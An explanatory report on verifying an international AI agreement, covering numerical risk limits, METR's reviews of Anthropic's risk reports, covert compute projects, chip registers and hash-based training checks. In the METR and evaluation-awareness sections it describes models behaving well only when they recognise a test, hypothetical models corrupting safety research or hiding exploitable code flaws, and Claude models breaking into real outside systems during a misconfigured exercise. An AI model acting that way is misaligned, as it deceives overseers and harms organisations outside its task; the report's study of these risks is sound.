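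Finally, someone has to estimate the risk. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information needed. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Each government would be tempted to understate its own risk and overstate the other's. A joint panel could avoid some of this bias, provided that the treaty specified how to settle disagreements, such as when half the panel estimates the risk at 0.01% and the other half at 1%.

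### Figures for reactors, aircraft and AI

Two scientists have proposed that AI adopt the kind of numerical risk limits and estimates used in older industries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged AI companies in 2025 to calculate the probability that an extremely powerful AI escapes human control. He named this probability the Compton constant after Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and later said he had approved the 1945 test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark estimated the Compton constant for a race to superintelligence at about 90%.

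The figures for other industries below come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Activity and harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aircraft: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plant: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Accident that kills 1,000 people, various industries and countries | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year |
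| AI, Russell's suggestion: human extinction | About 1 in 100 million a year |
| AI, the AI Futures Project's example: existential catastrophe caused by one company | 1 in 100 a month |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than ten million. Russell's figure is what the public might reasonably expect of any dangerous industry, while the AI Futures Project's is meant for a government that must also respond to what China does.

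A limit of 0.1% a year would be very loose by the standards of older industries. If the harm is extinction, everyone alive would face a one in 1,000 risk of death each year. That is ten times the level at which British regulators call the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable, and it counts the risk from only one of the two parties.

Copying an existing rule exactly would set an absurdly strict limit. A yearly limit of one in a million for an accident that kills 1,000 people allows an average of one thousandth of a death a year. For an event that kills eight billion people, the same average allows a yearly probability of about one in eight trillion. No one could show that any activity was that safe, so the rule would amount to a ban.

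States also have no single existing standard to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British limits on transporting dangerous substances are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Regulators also weigh benefits. American nuclear regulators compared reactors with coal, the competing source of electricity, and maritime regulators used airline revenues to work out how much benefit justifies one expected death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would capture what AI could do for science. Two governments could accept the same estimate of danger and still want different limits because they disagree about the benefits.

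### How shared risk adds up

A small annual risk grows when several parties take it for several years. If each of *n* parties has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of at least one disaster over *t* years is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* × *t*</sup>

For two parties at 0.1% a year over ten years, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%.

| Annual risk for each | Two parties, ten years | Six developers, ten years |
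|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% |

If each developer carries a 0.1% risk, going from two developers to six nearly triples the total risk, so a treaty should set its limit per country rather than per company. Under a per-company limit, country A could triple the risk it contributes without breaking the rules by licensing two more developers. With a national limit of 0.1%, three companies in A would have to keep to about 0.033% each.

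The formula assumes that the risks stay the same from year to year and are independent, so that a disaster in A is no more likely when there is one in B. But A and B would probably train their models in similar ways and share some flaws. Their disasters would then tend to coincide, which would make the chance of at least one somewhat lower than the table shows. If the figure of 0.1% is right, that chance cannot be higher than the simple sum, 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

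Shared mistakes in the estimate are more worrying. Suppose A and B use the same method, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 1% rather than 0.1%. The ten-year risk is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 18%, or 3.6%. Half of that risk comes from the one-in-ten case in which the method was wrong.

Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build and test their models, and he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small, though never zero. The annual figure could therefore fall as safety research improves, or rise as models become more capable. The arithmetic still shows how much risk a government accepts if it signs a fixed annual limit and the other parties use all of it.

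### Can anyone measure the probability?

Engineers can estimate the danger from a nuclear reactor because they know how often pumps and valves fail and can work out which combinations of failures would cause a meltdown. The world's civil reactors have also run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had at least five serious meltdowns, so engineers can use that record to correct bad estimates.

A record without disasters would take far too long to establish that the risk from AI is low. If the true risk were 0.1% a year per developer, the chance of *n* developer-years without a disaster would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 5% only after about 3,000 developer-years, so six developers would need 500 years to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. Their models would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

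Researchers can try to extrapolate from smaller accidents, which are more common. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke examined 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote code at Apollo Research. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. The two statistical curves that best described the data differ in how common very large losses are. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 on one curve and about $760,000 on the other. Since data on ordinary coding mistakes are consistent with such different estimates, they cannot determine the odds of a disaster far outside anything in the sample.

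That leaves expert judgement, which varies widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI. In one, he said he would tell governments that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, or about 0.5% a year. In the other, from April 2024, he put the existential threat at more than 50%. The essay also reports that MIRI's research scientists expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. On that view, every threshold in the table above would forbid building it.

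### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the models that the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model. One risk it covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems could use that access to tamper with the systems or with people's decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might corrupt safety research or hide flaws in code that a future model could exploit. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its February report, although it thought the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

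Anthropic's argument has eight parts and runs roughly as follows. The models probably cannot do much harm secretly, so Anthropic would probably have noticed any severe misalignment. The misalignment it has noticed is unlikely to do great harm. Undetected severe misalignment that appears in every kind of situation is very unlikely. A hidden tendency that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out, but the expected harm is low and monitoring would probably catch the model before a catastrophe. Anthropic also argued that it had considered the important ways things could go wrong, and that nobody was likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

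The claim about secrecy is important because if a model could deceive its overseers well, records showing no bad behaviour would be much weaker evidence that it was safe.

METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence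 suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions. A more thorough review might have found the safeguards stronger or weaker than they appeared.

The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited becomes weaker with every new model, and METR was already finding those limits hard to establish. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not put an upper bound on what it could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published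 in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. They were reassured by their own tests and by the absence of public reports of the model automating a whole field of research.

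None of these assessments contains a number that a treaty could use. Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 1 to 5% chance that a hidden and pervasive misalignment exists. Anthropic thinks it is "somewhat likely" to contain such a misalignment, so suppose also that the misalignment would escape its safeguards 25 to 45% of the time. The chance that it both exists and escapes is then 0.25% to 2.25%, which could put Anthropic above or below a 1% limit depending on how the two phrases are interpreted. A company and a friendly outside reviewer can accept this vagueness, but rival governments could not enforce a limit with it.

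### When models recognise tests

Developers and outside evaluators learn about a model's behaviour largely by putting it in invented situations and watching what it does. A model that recognises a situation as a test, which specialists call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it otherwise would. It may do so without planning to deceive anyone, because it has learned which behaviour earns approval in situations that look like tests.

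A worked example shows how much evidence this destroys. Suppose assessors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. They have a test that catches 90% of misaligned models, and safe models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that a misaligned model has an 80% chance of recognising the test and behaving well. The test then catches only 18% of misaligned models, and a pass lowers the probability that the model is misaligned from 10% to 8.4%. The assessors have learned very little from the same work and the same result. They might not realise this, because they can't do the second calculation without knowing how often the model recognises tests.

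In its review of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it has learned to treat strange situations as exercises, it may do real damage when one of them is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

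The search for these incidents also shows how hard they are to count. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, it found a fourth, seven months after the event, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An inspector from another country would have had to rely on Anthropic's first count or ask to read the transcripts.

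### Using probabilities to choose simpler limits

Given this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly as one input when setting limits on what models can do, and then rely on those limits from day to day. Assessors would trace the steps by which a model could cause a disaster, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable, and require safeguards before any model reached that level.

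The same method suits rival states, which could also use it to limit compute or the pace of research. The Iran nuclear deal worked this way. Negotiators limited centrifuges and uranium to achieve a one-year breakout time, and inspectors counted both but never measured the breakout time itself.

States could reach an AI agreement without sharing an estimate of the risk. Suppose state A's experts think training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP carry a 1% risk of losing control each year, and state B's experts put it at 0.1%. If both governments consider their own figure too high, they can agree to a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without discussing the difference. Each would probably find that easier than defending its estimate to the other.

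The weakness of this approach is that the simple limit reflects the danger less accurately over time. Better algorithms make a fixed cap on compute less strict, and a new use for existing models could create a danger that no one had considered. Somebody would have to repeat the estimate regularly, and a government that liked the old limit could dispute every revision.

Advocates of using probabilities directly can answer that only a limit on risk covers dangers that nobody thought to count separately. It also fixes the acceptable level in advance, before a company has a valuable model and a strong incentive to decide that its risk is tolerable. Developers can also reduce the danger in whatever way is cheapest, which rewards them for inventing better safeguards.

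This would require a wide margin for error. If A and B would tolerate a risk of 0.1% a year but think their estimates could be a hundred times too low, they should allow only activities with an estimated risk below 0.001%. British regulators use a less strict version with two limits. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to make it safer. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

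A wide safety margin, if applied strictly, could stop frontier AI development until the science improves, because assessors who cannot rule out a 1% risk of losing control can hardly certify a risk of 0.001%. People who want a halt would consider that the right result, since it puts the burden of proof on those creating the danger. A government that signed the agreement in order to keep developing AI would more likely press its assessors to lower their risk estimate than stop.

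Splitting the estimate between several people makes such pressure harder to apply. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues mention a scheme in which separate assessors judge the effect of AI on each of five steps, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, so no single assessor controls the result. But because the five probabilities are multiplied together, small biases can still produce a large error. If each assessor reports a probability 30% too low, the overall estimate is only 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 17%, of the true figure.

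Simpler limits are therefore a better basis for a first agreement. They also fit the evidence assessors now trust most, since METR relied more on what the models could not do than on judgements about their motives. A risk estimate could still serve as a warning. If either side's assessors put the risk above an agreed figure, the two governments would have to meet and reconsider the cap, but neither could declare the other in breach based on the estimate alone.

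### Who may consent to the risk?

A patient can accept a 2% chance of dying in an operation because the life at stake is the patient's own. If the United States and China accepted a 2% chance of a global disaster over ten years, they would be accepting it for about six and a half billion people who live elsewhere and have no vote in either country. Many of their own citizens might also refuse the risk, and nobody can ask people who are not yet born. On this view, no state has the right to accept such a risk for others, however small the probability or careful the estimate.

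The objection is strongest when the harm is permanent. People who live near a nuclear plant can campaign to close it, and survivors of an accident can sue, but extinction would leave nobody to do either. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds rely most on the ethics of overall benefit, and that regulators can also judge a risk by whether the people affected consented to it.

Countries outside an agreement may not have consented to the risk it allows, but they could face more risk without it. If two countries would otherwise race, each with a 1% annual risk of losing control, limiting each to 0.1% would lower the ten-year danger to everyone else from 18% to 2%. Refusing to sign because outsiders had not consented would leave them worse off. This justifies the reduction, but it does not show that the remaining 2% is acceptable, particularly if the two countries could have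 stopped altogether. Governments already impose global risks without consent, through nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, but that does not show that they are justified in doing so.

A halt would also harm people who did not consent to it, including patients who die during the delay from diseases AI might have cured. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Most people still see a difference between withholding a possible cure and exposing someone to a new danger, and the case for delay does not require the two to count equally.

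Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow time for that debate. States could give outsiders some say by consulting them on the risk threshold, as American nuclear regulators consulted the public in the 1980s, and by letting countries outside the agreement nominate some of the assessors. They could also word the threshold as a ceiling that they must try to stay well below, so that nobody could treat it as permission to run that much risk.

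Space law offers a precedent for compensation. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if the state is not at fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI would give A and B a reason to keep their risk down and offer other countries something in return for bearing it. It could cover an attack that damaged hospitals or banks abroad, but no payment could compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control.

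## Could a country hide a large AI project?

A cap on computing restrains only the chips that inspectors know about. A country could keep to the cap in every data centre it declares and break it in a secret one. In *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort had gone into controlling known chips and less into finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail. A small site looks much like any other building, and better algorithms keep reducing the size of site that a dangerous project needs.

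### How large would a covert project have to be?

The answer depends mostly on the cap. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. A thousand H100s would therefore deliver:

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The thousand chips would get there in:

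10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster needs 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, drew 946 megawatts, almost 700 times as much. If Colossus 2 contained only H100s, it could finish the same training run in about an hour.

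| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A would have to hide a 140-megawatt site to exceed that figure within a month, or a 1.4-megawatt site to exceed MIRI's cap in the same time.

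Very large AI projects are hard to hide, but a country could hide a small one without much difficulty. A low cap on training compute leaves the widest margin for safety, but it is also the easiest to break in secret. A country would gain less by breaking it, though, since a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is less than a hundredth the size of Grok-3's.

### A register of chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that states track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could start following chips before they reach any data centre, because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes most of the chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make.

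A register would list each chip by serial number when it was made. It would then record the chip's testing, packaging, sale and shipment, up to its installation in a data centre that inspectors could visit. An owner who later moved, resold or scrapped the chip would have to report that too. Inspectors could then compare totals. If memory makers had delivered enough memory for 1.1 million chips and the register listed only a million, someone would have to account for the difference.

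Koopmanschap and Barten would add two rules. Governments would normally bar chips and chipmaking equipment from leaving the monitored system, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. They consider these rules technically sufficient for new chips at present, because nobody could build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips. But they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China has its own chip factories, and American officials estimated that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. That is a small share of world output but 200 times the number in the example above, so a register that covered only TSMC's chips would not be enough.

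Once a chip is in place, inspectors could visit to count it and leave cameras to show that nobody removes it. Or the chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so if a server's signal reaches the chip and the reply returns within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. This would spare the host country some visits, but each chip would have to sign its replies with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

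*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Much of that effort would go into checking what declared chips are used for, which is a separate problem from finding undeclared ones.

### Chips that the register would miss

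If states began a register of AI chips tomorrow, millions of chips would already be in use. States could require owners to declare these chips by a deadline and treat any unregistered chip found afterwards as a violation. They would still need an independent count to compare with the declarations.

Epoch AI has begun to account for the world's frontier AI chips using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI had located held only about 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

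Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the missing chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a thousand chips could break a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Chips sold legally before the register began are easier to trace than smuggled ones. In January 2026 the American government reopened a route for Nvidia to sell its H200, a successor to the H100, to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Nvidia should know the buyer and quantity for each of those sales. Smugglers falsify the records from the start, and by early 2024 they were moving H100s into China on a large scale, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Chinese buyers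 of smuggled chips would also have a reason not to declare them during any amnesty, unless both governments promised not to punish the buyers or seize the chips.

### What satellites can see

Satellites are the most useful way to look for large sites because they need no permission from the country below. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, which they estimate is equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and none below that size. The four it missed had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

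Larger AI clusters are harder to hide because their cooling equipment is more conspicuous. Ten thousand H100 chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A thousand H100s need only air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

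This is one study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one, and Clymer did not test the program on disguised buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said it may overlook sites below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI also acknowledges on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who is using it.

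Thermal images also help show whether a site is running, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data centre that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling equipment was on the roof and the whole roof was cold, so the surveyors concluded that the data centre was not yet operating. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, could fly its drones close to the building, but a government can keep foreign drones out of its airspace. A warm roof also does not show whether the machines below are training AI or mining cryptocurrency.

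Some researchers worry about places that cameras can't see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal data centres on the seabed. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated this before, and it is still unclear whether anyone could build such centres on the scale that frontier training requires.

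### Electricity and purchase records

A data centre's electricity use hardly changes between day and night, whereas most offices and shops use far less at night, so an electricity company could search its records for large, steady customers. A site with 10,000 H100s would stand out from ordinary businesses, but so would a smelter, a paper mill or a chip factory. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many sites over a few years, but not the millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much electricity as a hundred H100s.

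The electricity records also belong to the country under suspicion. If the government controls the electricity company, it could alter them, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them. Electricity records are therefore useful for narrowing down a list of suspicious buildings, but much less so if the country does not cooperate.

Purchase records are another source of evidence, because anyone building a data centre has to buy chillers, transformers and networking equipment as well as chips. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests combining these records as banks and police combine financial records to detect money laundering (AML stands for anti-money-laundering). The post describes a tool that some Ukrainians built to estimate their country's computing capacity by searching the government's procurement website. A large order from an unknown company would be a good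 reason to look at a satellite image of its address. But purchases for a secret military project would not be on a public website, and a chiller order for an AI data centre looks much like any other chiller order.

### Informants, intelligence and inspections

People can reveal a project that is too small for a satellite to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. States could introduce these sooner than new monitoring hardware. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well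 they lie.

Some invented numbers show why the size of the staff matters. Suppose that 500 people understand what a covert project is for, and that each has a 0.2% chance a year of telling the other side. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is:

1 − 0.998<sup>500</sup> ≈ 63%

There would be an even chance of a leak within about eight months. If only 50 people knew, the chance would be about 10% a year, reaching even odds after seven years. AI systems that do more of the research could therefore make cheating safer, because fewer people would have to keep the secret.

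The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to reveal the project, but a police state can prevent this by choosing loyal staff and watching them. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. By then it had been running for more than fifteen years. An AI agreement could improve the odds of detection by offering informants asylum and money, and by giving inspectors the right to interview engineers in private, preferably abroad, with their families accompanying them.

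Interviews might also reveal work that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, grouped partly by what they target, such as covert projects. If several well-known AI researchers stop publishing and nobody can say where they work, intelligence agencies have a lead that they could not have got from counting chips.

An inspection on request is the most reliable way to settle a suspicion, since inspectors who find a room full of chips need little further evidence. But it can't be used to search a whole country, because somebody must first name a building. Governments have also found such inspections hard to agree on. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the number of annual inspections summed up the gap between American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. The United States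 wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests and had no inspections.

Inspectors would need to reach a suspected AI site faster than a suspected uranium site. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access, but uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. In 24 days, a thousand H100s could complete more than 80% of a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run, and their owner could then copy the model elsewhere and remove the chips. The empty building's unusually large power and cooling equipment would be suspicious but would not prove what had happened there.

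### How much could China hide?

One of the few numerical estimates, from the AI Futures Project, is for a secret project by a Chinese government that starts diverting chips a year before an agreement begins. It gives an 80% chance that the project could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China diverts the chips competently and that the United States competently applies the policies the group recommends.

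In the group's scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the range would be about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate was 1.5 million. At the speed assumed above, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could take 19 days to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the limit in the imaginary agreement between A and B.

These figures describe how many chips China could divert before the agreement began. They don't include the chance that the United States would discover the project afterwards, or how long that would take. The group thinks an agreement would very probably expose a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually, but it is less sure of this unless verification tools improve. It also expects a project of that size to progress slowly, because it would have roughly 1/200 as many chips as the AI research done openly, which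 would use about half the world's chips.

The estimate is a judgement, since there is no record of past covert AI projects to learn from. The group admits that its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain. The estimate is also more optimistic than the count of existing chips would suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips could remain unaccounted for, which is about 5% of their world total, compared with 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Some of the difference comes from the policies the group assumes, so a government that adopted weaker ones should expect China to be able to hide more. China would want a similar estimate for the United States, where companies own far more chips that could be diverted.

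### Training spread over many small sites

A country could split a covert project across several sites. In distributed training, groups of chips in different buildings work on the same model and exchange updates over a network. Developers normally avoid this for their largest runs because chips sit idle while they wait for updates, but a government trying to evade satellites might accept the lost time. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres.

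MIRI's draft agreement has a gap of this kind. It lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the draft also uses a network speed, 25 gigabits a second, to decide which chips belong to the same cluster. This is slower than the connections inside AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or office. The drafters wanted to keep ordinary people from breaking the rule by accident, and assumed that training over slower connections would be impractical. If such training becomes practical, 63 legal clusters could together match the thousand H100s in the example. Each would use about 22 kilowatts, too little for satellites or electricity companies to detect.

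The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it still used specialised AI chips. The article also quotes an estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. These figures are reassuring for an agreement with a high cap on training compute, but less so for one with a low cap. If a frontier run takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is where MIRI's ban would begin.

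A register of individual chips would close much of this gap, because a thousand missing chips would show up as missing whether they were in one building or 63. But the register would have to include university laboratories and small companies, which MIRI's exemption was meant to spare. Spreading a project out also has drawbacks for a state that is cheating, because each extra site needs a building, a power supply and somebody to repair the machines, which gives informants more to report.

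### The growing stock of chips

The longer states wait to start a register, the more unregistered computing power it will have to trace. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a register that starts a year late will have to trace about 2.5 times as much, and one that starts two years late more than six times as much.

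If the register started early, chips sold before it would make up about 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. A government that had hidden some of them would fall further and further behind the declared projects, as long as it could not obtain new chips and the agreement let the declared stock keep growing. Under a halt, the hidden chips would stay useful for longer because nobody else would be moving ahead.

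Newer chips also do more computation per unit of electricity, so a small site can do more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's data centres had the computing power of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, with 237 megawatts of computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At the 2026 ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents and take nearly a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the 2028 ratio, the site would look no larger from above but would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and take four months.

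## How could inspectors check what declared chips are doing without learning secrets?

Inspectors can use a register to learn where chips are, but the same chips that answer customers' questions can also train a forbidden model. Under an agreement, country A would have to prove to country B that its declared chips do only permitted work, and reveal almost nothing else. The simplest proof would be to show B all the code, training data, user conversations and model weights, but B could then copy the model.

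Amodo, an engineering firm that builds hardware for such checks, says A might have to prove, for example, that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones, that the model on them has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that developers' reports about their own systems do not replace outside checks, so A's word would not be enough.

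People in both countries are interested in such methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checks can avoid exposing model weights or trade secrets. Lawfare explains that cryptographers already know how one party can run an agreed program on private data and convince another that the result is genuine while revealing only the result. Doing this for a whole data centre, on chips that one side distrusts, is much harder.

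### Shavit's proposal

Much of the current work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a large language model of the time. The proposal relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who has the file can calculate the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, or in practice find a different file with the same hash. If A gives B the hash of a record today, which cryptographers call a commitment, and produces the record next month, B can tell whether A has changed it.

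In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would interrupt the chip's work at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and save a hash of that copy. Because the moments are random, A could not swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A would also keep a "training transcript" for each run, with the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and copies of the full weights saved at regular intervals.

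Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the saved hashes and ask A for the transcripts that explain them. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so they would repeat only a few short stretches. For each one, they would start from a saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. They would do this in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

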